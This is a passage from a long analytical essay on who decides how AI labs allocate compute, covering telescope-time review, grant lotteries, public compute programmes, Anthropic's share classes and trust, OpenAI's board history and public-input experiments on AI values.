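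In Ai2's view, the main benefit is that people now argue about how much GPU time a project deserves openly, when they set budgets, instead of case by case in the daily running of the cluster. People still choose between projects, but the order in which jobs run can no longer reverse their decision unnoticed. A lab could adopt this part without giving staff more power over the budgets.

### Review by experts

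The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the research programmes of the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, uses panels of astronomers from other institutions to rank proposals and recommend which should get telescope time. The institute's director makes the final decision and usually follows their advice. For Webb's fourth year of observations, astronomers submitted nearly 2,400 proposals and requested about nine hours for each hour available.

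The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme similarly allocates up to 60% of the time on the department's largest supercomputers. Scientists judge the value of each proposal, and specialists separately check whether the team's software can make good use of a machine that large.

Expert referees often disagree about which proposals are best. The astronomer Ferdinando Patat analysed about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory in a 2018 paper. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, a second referee did the same only about a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. For two panels of six referees, he estimated the figure at about 55%. So for many decent proposals, success depends heavily on who is on the panel.

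Observatories have tried to make the process fairer. In 2018 Hubble's reviewers stopped seeing applicants' names. Until then, men had usually had higher success rates than women. In the first anonymous round, the panels accepted 8.7% of proposals led by women and 8.0% of those led by men, a difference of about one proposal among the 40 accepted. Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, who compared the round with many earlier ones, still concluded that anonymity was a promising way to reduce bias. Anonymity would be harder to achieve inside an AI lab, where a reviewer could often guess the team from the idea.

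The European Southern Observatory also tested a system in which applicants review each other's proposals. Around 170 volunteers read eight proposals each. Wolfgang Kerzendorf, Patat and their colleagues found no statistical difference between the volunteers' rankings and those of a normal panel.

This looks practical for a lab. If the leaders of the 300 projects on OpenAI's old list each reviewed eight of the others for half an hour apiece, it would take each leader half a day, and every project would get four hours of expert reading. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki could have given each project eight minutes at most.

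Applicants might mark down their rivals. To discourage this, Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari, who proposed a scheme of this kind for telescope time in 2009, suggested rewarding reviewers whose rankings were close to everyone else's. But that also penalises a reviewer who sees merit in an unpopular idea. The incentive would be especially bad for recipe B in the earlier example, which loses every small test but wins at full scale.

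A panel has little reason to give one project an enormous share of the machine, because it would have to turn down dozens of other proposals it thinks are good. Observatories partly address this by letting the director allocate some time personally. In December 1995 Hubble's director, Robert Williams, used his discretionary time to point the telescope at an almost empty patch of sky for ten days. Some colleagues expected to see very little. The picture, the Hubble Deep Field, showed about 3,000 galaxies and became one of the telescope's most important results.

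This is fair evidence for leaving decisions with executives, since one person risked ten days on the project and it succeeded. But ten days is less than 3% of a year, and the panels kept allocating most of the rest. A lab could copy the arrangement by giving reviewers most of the exploratory compute and its chief scientist a fixed reserve.

Supercomputer centres sometimes give one job the whole machine. The queue for Frontier, the Department of Energy's machine at Oak Ridge, favours very large jobs, which can use the entire computer for around 12 hours at a time. A training run could work within this limit by saving its progress and continuing later, but keeping the machine for months would be difficult.

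### Drawing lots

If experts can't reliably tell the 20th-best proposal from the 40th, it may be fairer and quicker to choose between them at random. Some funding bodies do this with grants. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer grants by drawing lots among applications that assessors consider good enough. Mengyao Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that 63% of the applicants they surveyed thought a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40% thought it acceptable and 37% didn't. Applicants who had won were keener on lotteries than those who had lost.

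The British Academy began awarding some small research grants by lottery in 2022, and has since reported applications from a wider range of universities and ethnic backgrounds. That change doesn't show whether lotteries lead to better research. The lottery also allocates money rather than machine time, though I doubt many applicants would think it fairer for one than for the other.

For a flagship run a lottery would be absurd. Nobody would spend $130 million or more on a recipe picked out of a hat.

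The idea is more attractive for mid-sized tests. The lab in the first section had 216 million chip-hours for a quarter's research. It could use 1% of that to run eight tests as large as Reflection's biggest, chosen by lot from proposals that passed a basic check but were rejected by its leaders. Eight tests would probably not find a recipe B, but a few years of these draws would start to show how often the leaders reject good ideas.

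### Publicly owned compute

Some governments now provide AI compute to people outside the big companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) names the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Europe's EuroHPC as examples of publicly funded computing power pooled for wide access. Neither programme decides what a frontier lab does with its chips, but with enough compute, either could still help someone whose idea a lab has rejected.

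NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Twenty-eight private partners donated computing credits and other help, according to Granted AI's *$195 Billion in One Month*. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers who want independence from the labs partly rely on their donations. The foundation and other federal agencies decide who may apply and which subjects have priority, and reviewers assess the proposals, all without a vote by users.

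The foundation has also invited bids for a permanent operations centre, with a single award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. OpenAI spent that much on cloud computing every four hours in 2025. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference in scale, because the centre would coordinate the resource and most of the chips come from elsewhere.

California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, has the most inclusive planning process of the three programmes. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to design it, with seats for universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts. The members are to recommend how CalCompute should choose projects, in a report due by 1 January 2027. The plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Labour and consumer advocates would help write the rules, which they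 cannot do at any frontier lab. However, nobody has promised users a vote once the cluster is running.

Europe is further ahead with hardware. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, runs a network of AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with help for companies and researchers. Its governing board, made up of the European Commission and the member governments, sets the rules for the EU's share of the machines, and host countries allocate the rest. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. Their largest access category starts at 50,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what Reflection needed for one of its biggest tests.

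Europe's most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. That is about 1.4% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A run the size of GPT-4.5's, at the low end of the estimate, would take all of JUPITER for 150 days, and every other user would have to wait. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 more advanced chips each, one of which could finish the same run in 36 days or less.

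The BigScience workshop, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained its language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The run used 384 chips for almost four months, or about 1.1 million chip-hours. The researchers formed working groups and made the design decisions together, so a large, loosely organised collaboration can agree on a single run. But French public bodies had granted the compute for that purpose, and the researchers didn't have to cancel each other's projects to free it up. The run also used only about 1% of the chip-hours in the low estimate for GPT-4.5, and its chips were slower.

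### Who gets influence

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that public compute moves gatekeeping from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules, rather than removing it. The same is true of credits and panels. The table's last column is a judgement about frontier-scale runs, which none of these systems has had to handle.

| System | Who sets the rules | Who has influence over projects | Could it support a run that needs most of the machine? |
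| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit market | Whoever issues the credits | People with credits, in proportion to how many they have | Only if nearly everyone pools credits, or managers give one team far more |
| Time budgets | Whoever sets the budgets | Teams, within their budgets | Yes, if the budget allows it and the chips are free together |
| Expert review | The institution that runs the machine | Reviewers, with a reserve for the director | Possible, but reviewers would have to reject almost everything else |
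| Lottery | Whoever decides which proposals qualify | Nobody, once the draw starts | Not sensibly |
| Public compute | Government agencies and boards | Officials and the reviewers they appoint | In principle, but current machines are small for it |

None of these methods is democratic in itself. A market gives the most influence to people with the most credits, and peer review gives it to experts. Google Brain's system was fairly egalitarian because every researcher received credits, but Google could have kept the market and given most of the credits to a few favourites.

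Garrido-Merchán takes a test from Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In the long-lasting arrangements she studied, most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. He considers this the clearest difference between a commons and a company, where the owners set the rules.

By that test, an astronomer who reviews other applicants' proposals has some influence over this year's observations but not over how the system works. Brain's researchers could spend their credits as they liked, but there is no sign that they could decide how many each person received. A lab could go further by letting its staff vote on the size of the credit allowances, or elect the review panel and decide how much compute to allocate by lottery. Executives could still cancel the arrangement whenever they needed the chips for a flagship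 model, unless somebody had the power to stop them.

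## Who can overrule a lab's executives?

In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The board also usually approves the annual budget and the biggest contracts. The leading AI companies all depart from this arrangement, and at most of them the people who decide how to use compute also have a large say in who sits on the board.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

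Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has five classes of stock, listed on the cover of its October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
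| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Each of the seven founders has one vote in the company, and four votes can settle an ordinary matter, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those four founders can then outvote all the other shareholders, including the other three founders. A founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep their vote. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce the Class F share's 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

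If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the way the Class A votes split (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). With seven founders, a yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely once one of them leaves, because six can divide evenly. The share disappears when fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

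Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The general vote elects the other three. Anthropic created the trust because it didn't want directors to answer only to investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to that legal form. The trust lets people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose directors who will weigh these interests.

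The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI research, so they would probably need advice to judge whether a given split of compute was reasonable.

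Trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before appointing one, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, which a listed company would normally have to fill with independent directors. An executive therefore learns in advance who will help choose most of her board, though the notice requirement gives her no veto.

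The founders' jobs give them more influence over compute than their special share does, because shareholders don't vote on compute budgets. Dario Amodei is chief executive, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Christopher Olah leads interpretability, the study of how models work inside, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Several of the executives therefore control the majority of the shareholder vote that might restrain them.

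### Why board seats don't control a quarter's compute

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It exercises power through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives.

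Suppose that in January the trustees come to believe that safety research is getting too few chips. To change this against the executives' wishes, they would have to go through several steps:

1. Find out how the company is dividing its compute.
2. Ask the directors they chose to raise the matter with the board.
3. If those directors refuse, remove them and recruit others.
4. Wait for the new directors to win a board vote, either to instruct the chief executive or to appoint another one.
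5. Rely on managers to carry out the instruction in the daily meetings where teams argue for chips.

This could easily take two months. The lab in the first section, with 216 million chip-hours for a quarter's research, would have used 144 million of them by then. The board can't recover those hours, and if the managers have started a large training run, stopping it would waste much of the compute already used on it.

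A board has more control over decisions that come up rarely and last a long time. It can refuse to sign a chip contract that runs to 2045, or set a rule before the quarter begins. Nothing in the trust's design would stop directors from adopting a compute floor for other research, like the one Krishna Rao described for model development, and asking for monthly figures. Those figures could go to the board's existing safety and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The trustees' choice of directors therefore matters much more if those directors make rules in advance than if they wait for a dispute.

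The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. When loops (2026) examined the company's charter in October for *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over a compute budget, he would have decided the matter, though he presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

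### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic has long had some way for shareholders to override the trustees. According to ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company described "failsafe" provisions under which large enough supermajorities could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's earlier charter, quoted in the same source, set the thresholds. From November 2025, one route required the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The other required 85% of all general votes.

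By September 2026, the charter no longer contained those provisions. Loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, who vote through their Class E shares. These shares expire when the founders' Class F share does, so they can do this only while at least three founders remain. After that, the trust becomes much stronger, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company. The board will also divide at that point into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need more than one election to replace all the directors they choose.

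Almost all of an employee's Class E votes depend on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If an early engineer has pledged 100,000 shares and a recent recruit has pledged 1,000, the engineer has about 100 times as many votes. Someone who joined last month, or who needs the money, may have hardly any. Staff can't use these votes to move chips between projects, because the votes apply only to certain protections in the company's structure.

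How much this protects the trust depends on the majority the founders need. Support from the staff with the largest pledges might be enough if they needed half of the Class E votes, but if they needed 85%, employees holding a little over 15% could block them. Either way, the trustees are least secure when the founders and most of the staff side against them. That is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI's board faced such an alliance in 2023 and lost.

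### OpenAI and the founder-controlled companies

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which now controls a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. When the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The foundation then held about 26% of the stock, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has since raised more money, which changes the percentages but not the foundation's right to choose directors.

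On paper, OpenAI's foundation is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, because it can fill every seat on the company's board and no founder holds a special share that could outvote it. But at the conversion, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman. If the foundation had reviewed a compute plan that the company's board had approved, nearly all of its directors would have been reviewing their own decision. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the foundation's safety and security committee. That committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but by then the company has already used the compute to train it.

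Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares in its parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes per share. Neither is chief executive, but together they have just over half of all votes and can replace the board that the executives answer to. This may help explain how Brin can reportedly overrule executives and move chips to projects he likes, despite being outside the reporting line.

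Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and has about 60% of its votes. In autumn 2026 a plan to preserve his control was challenged in the Delaware Court of Chancery, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Judges there can rule on whether a company changed its voting rules fairly, but they don't review how it uses its chips.

Elon Musk holds a similar position at SpaceX. He is chief executive, and the company's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power with him, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* noted. A researcher at xAI who objected to renting chips to Anthropic had nobody above Musk to appeal to.

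| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Are they separate from the executives? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trustees | Yes, but founders and employees together can overrule them |
| OpenAI | The foundation's directors | Barely, since nearly all of them also sat on the company's board at the conversion |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Partly, since neither is chief executive but Brin reportedly intervenes |
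| Meta | Zuckerberg | No |
| SpaceX | Musk | No |

### What staff can do without a vote

OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they were free to put the nonprofit's mission first. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

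The staff had no vote, but the company would have been worth little without them. Almost all of them signed, they could all leave for the same place, and only the small board could give them what they wanted. Many also owned equity in the company, which was valued at more than $80 billion. This is strong evidence that employees can defeat a board. But they did it to restore a chief executive, so we can infer little from it about whether they would unite against a chief executive over how he used compute.

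Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that weekend that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. Three years later, Anthropic has given its founders and employees a formal way to challenge the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff objected, the founders could try to assemble the votes to overrule the trust, without needing a threat of mass resignation.

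In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who work at AI labs signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, about how fast those labs develop AI. They outnumbered OpenAI's staff in 2023 but had much less power, because they were spread across competing employers. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than a quarter of its roughly 5,300 employees that September. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. An employer can answer a demand to slow down by pointing to its competitors, but OpenAI's directors couldn't answer the demand to reinstate Altman that way in 2023, because no other company could reinstate him.

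Researchers who are unhappy about compute usually act alone. Andrew Dai left Google because he didn't expect to get enough chips for his idea, and Noam Shazeer left after losing chips he already had. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from inside "voice", and argued that a believable threat of exit can make people listen to a complaint. How much a lab will offer to keep a researcher depends on what it would lose if that researcher left.

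Suppose two researchers have equally good ideas, but losing the first would delay a flagship model and cost the lab $50 million, while losing the second would cost $500,000 in recruitment and lost time. At $2 per chip-hour, it would be worth offering the first at most 25 million chip-hours to stay and the second at most 250,000, slightly less than the compute for one of Reflection's largest tests. With customers waiting, a chip-hour is worth more to the lab than its rental price, so both offers would be smaller, but the first would still be 100 times as large as the second.

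Threatening to leave mainly helps people who are hard to replace and whom other labs want. Anna Goldie planned to found a company and got an offer of more compute. A person who labels training data, or a new graduate in a crowded speciality, would probably get no such offer. Even scarce staff have limited power, as Shazeer found.

A researcher's resignation doesn't necessarily help the work they leave behind. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "a lot more to do". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, while his former colleagues at OpenAI still had to ask the same executives for compute.

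AI may be changing which employees are hard for labs to replace. Mint reported that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a lab can do the same work with fewer engineers, many of them will have less bargaining power. But the few who direct large numbers of AI agents may become even harder to replace. Both changes would widen the gap between the researchers executives have to listen to and everyone else.

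### Would seats on the board help?

German law gives workers more dependable power. Companies there have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers and approves major transactions. Under a system called codetermination, employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers and half of it in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

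Economists long worried that giving workers board seats would discourage investment. If workers could use their seats to turn the gains from a new factory into higher pay, owners would have less reason to build it. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a change in German law. In August 1994 the government stopped requiring worker seats in newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing ones had to keep theirs. The economists compared firms formed shortly before and shortly after the change. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed, to account for other differences between older and newer firms.

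The firms with worker seats invested more. They had more capital in total and per worker, and they outsourced less of their production. They didn't pay higher wages than similar firms, and the researchers found no clear effect on profits. One explanation the researchers offer is that board seats make cooperation easier by letting workers and owners talk regularly and bargain over investment.

For an AI lab, this suggests that giving staff a third of the board seats wouldn't deter investors from funding chips. It also gives less reason to hope that worker directors would slow a lab down, because the German firms built up more capital. The comparison is limited, though, because these were mostly ordinary firms with fewer than 500 employees, and the study didn't measure which research projects they chose. Staff at AI labs also often own valuable shares, so their interests may already be closer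 to investors' than a German factory worker's were.

If Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees all worked in Germany, the law would give them six of twelve seats on a supervisory board. Those six directors could not block a decision if the shareholders' side stayed united. But an elected director could see the compute plan, ask why a team had received so little, and tell the board about ideas like Dai's board-game project that never reach an executive. Confidentiality rules would prevent the director from sharing most figures with colleagues, however, and a supervisory board is as removed from daily decisions about who gets chips as Anthropic's trustees are.

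### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

The main argument for concentrating control is that investors might otherwise push a lab to neglect its mission. Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic after the listing, according to Zinner's figures, and both supply it with compute while competing with it. Serving customers brings in money now, whereas research may take years to do so. Because the founders and the trust control the board, shareholders who want quick returns can't elect directors who would move chips out of research.

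The founders can point to things they have given up. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so it could "direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities". It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Some financial evidence also supports founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class companies trailed by 2.4 points.

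This evidence is inconclusive. Founders of the most promising companies have the bargaining power to keep their votes, which may explain Ritter's comparison, and share prices don't measure whether a company served the public. OpenAI's retreat from Sora suggests that skipping video was also good business for a lab that sells mainly to programmers and companies. Investors could not have taken over Anthropic's board even without the founders' Class F share, because the trust already chose four of the seven directors. The Legal 500 reports that the first draft of the prospectus did not include that share. Adding it gave the founders three board seats and the final say on matters that go to a general shareholder vote, so it strengthened their position against the trust as well as against investors.

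Suppliers and creditors can also put pressure on a lab without votes. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though he gives no sign that any supplier has used these rights to influence it. Because Anthropic has long-term compute contracts, it has to consider its creditors' views regardless of who elects its board.

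People appointed to guard a mission can also damage it. Fortune (2026) describes a paper, co-written by the scholar Fried, that calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there, so the directors lost control of the sales they had tried to stop. Similarly, OpenAI's directors tried to restrain Altman in 2023, and he ended up with a board more to his liking. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 conversion hasn't solved the underlying problem.

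The objection to concentrated control is that people outside the company have no remedy when those in control are wrong. Anthropic's directors must balance the public's interests against shareholders', but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million would have bought about 22,500 shares. A person harmed by a model can sue over the harm, but not over the company's decision to give safety research too few chips the year before.

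Activist shareholders spent years trying to raise policy issues, including children's safety, at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal he opposed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. Outsiders can sometimes make a founder-controlled company pay, but this settlement came after children had been using Meta's products for years.

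State attorneys general can also constrain OpenAI's executives, because they supervise charities and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety conditions before they let OpenAI's 2025 conversion go ahead. Private individuals have had less success. Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued over OpenAI's departure from its original purpose, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

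A lab could give its trustees more information without giving investors more power. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn its trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It could extend that duty to large changes in how it divides compute, and give trustees the figures each month with the executives' reasons. The trustees still couldn't reallocate compute themselves, but they would know about a change before the quarter's compute was used up, and could ask their directors to stop it.

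## Should the public have a say, and what has it been asked so far?

The people who can put pressure on a lab's executives are mostly founders, trustees, investors and staff. Almost everyone else who will live with the results of its research has no formal way to influence that research. Philosophers disagree about whether this is unjust. Several labs have asked the public for advice anyway, so we can check what they were willing to ask about.

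### The claim of people who are affected

The usual argument for giving the public a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a share in decisions that affect them. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* starts from the same idea and warns that large companies may overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns for the sake of competition and profit.

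Suppose a lab takes chips from a team that studies how models deceive people and gives them to a team that makes models better at bookkeeping. A bookkeeper who has never used the lab's products may lose her job sooner, and she shares the risk if the next model is deceptive. The gains go mainly to the lab's customers and shareholders. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it, including her.

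Being affected by a decision can't be enough by itself to give someone a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, yet none of them has a right to vote on it. A lab could similarly argue that it paid for its chips and may use them as it likes. The comparison is weak because a company has much less of a claim to its machines than a person has to her own life. Societies already limit what factory owners may do with equipment that endangers the neighbours.

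*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a narrower test. It argues that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. The decision about how much compute goes to safety research probably passes, but the choice between two ways of training a coding model probably doesn't, because outsiders have too little at stake. So the test supports a public say over the broad split of compute much more than over individual projects.

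### Customers, governments and the cost of taking part

Customers already influence labs through what they buy, and Ovadya and colleagues say users should ideally make most decisions about AI for themselves. But purchases don't reflect harm to other people, and switching is hard once a phone or a workplace relies on one AI system. Customers also can't reward a lab for the compute it uses on safety research if they can't see how much it uses.

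Money also gives customers very unequal influence. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot spends $240 a year, so an organisation that spends $10 million a year has as much influence as about 42,000 such subscribers. People who don't use AI have no influence this way, though many of them are worried about it. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, carried out by the polling company YouGov in late 2025. Of the people who didn't use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work.

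Another reply is that elected governments already regulate companies. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, considers broad public participation redundant for this reason and makes four other objections. He thinks decisions about AI don't generally need the democratic justification that a state's laws do. Participation takes a lot of time and money, which can itself create injustice. A crowd can overlook moral problems or create new ones. He also thinks more participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions.

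The objection that public input is redundant is weaker for compute than for many other AI decisions, because no US law specifies how a lab must divide its chips. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies know more than regulators and can act faster, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are not very democratic themselves. None of this is a reason to do without regulation, and they don't suggest it is.

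The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. People with spare time and an interest in technology are the most likely to take part, and their views may not be typical. Some teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with public input found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Organisers can get a more representative group by picking participants at random and paying them, but that costs more.

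Participation can also give people no real influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, described a ladder of citizen participation. She put consultation on the middle rungs, labelled "tokenism", where officials listen to people but keep all the power. A lab could likewise survey thousands of people and publish the results without changing its priorities.

Some people think the case for participation survives these objections. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common sceptical arguments are plausible at first glance but mistaken. Much of the case depends on what a lab asks the public and what it must do with the answer.

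### What the labs have asked

In May 2023 OpenAI invited teams to design democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. It chose ten from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that public views changed often, even from day to day. That would be a problem for a lab seeking public guidance on a training run lasting months. But one team produced chatbot guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models' behaviour.

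In 2023, Anthropic trained a model using rules that members of the public had helped choose. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on proposed rules on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. The resulting "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written.

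In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as the other and showed less social bias. So public input needn't make a model worse, at least when it concerns the model's values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process was a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone.

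The public constitution had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of its clauses in training a deployed model. The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a different origin. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers.

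Meta has used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative group answers a survey, studies balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Its first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should treat users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). About 60% had used ChatGPT. The others were generally more cautious at the start, but the lab found that the two groups' views usually moved closer together during the discussions, a change that an ordinary poll would have missed. At another forum in October 2024, participants discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, should personalise their help.

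In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a larger exercise of its own. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI's staff and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec where the rankings differed. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and turned down the rest.

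In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the prompts, didn't check the final proposals with participants, and asked people to judge each reply without weighing one principle against another. This method would work badly for allocating compute, where every choice is a trade-off. In a follow-up, *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues tested whether criteria that participants had written could predict which replies people would prefer. The criteria correctly predicted the preferred reply in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

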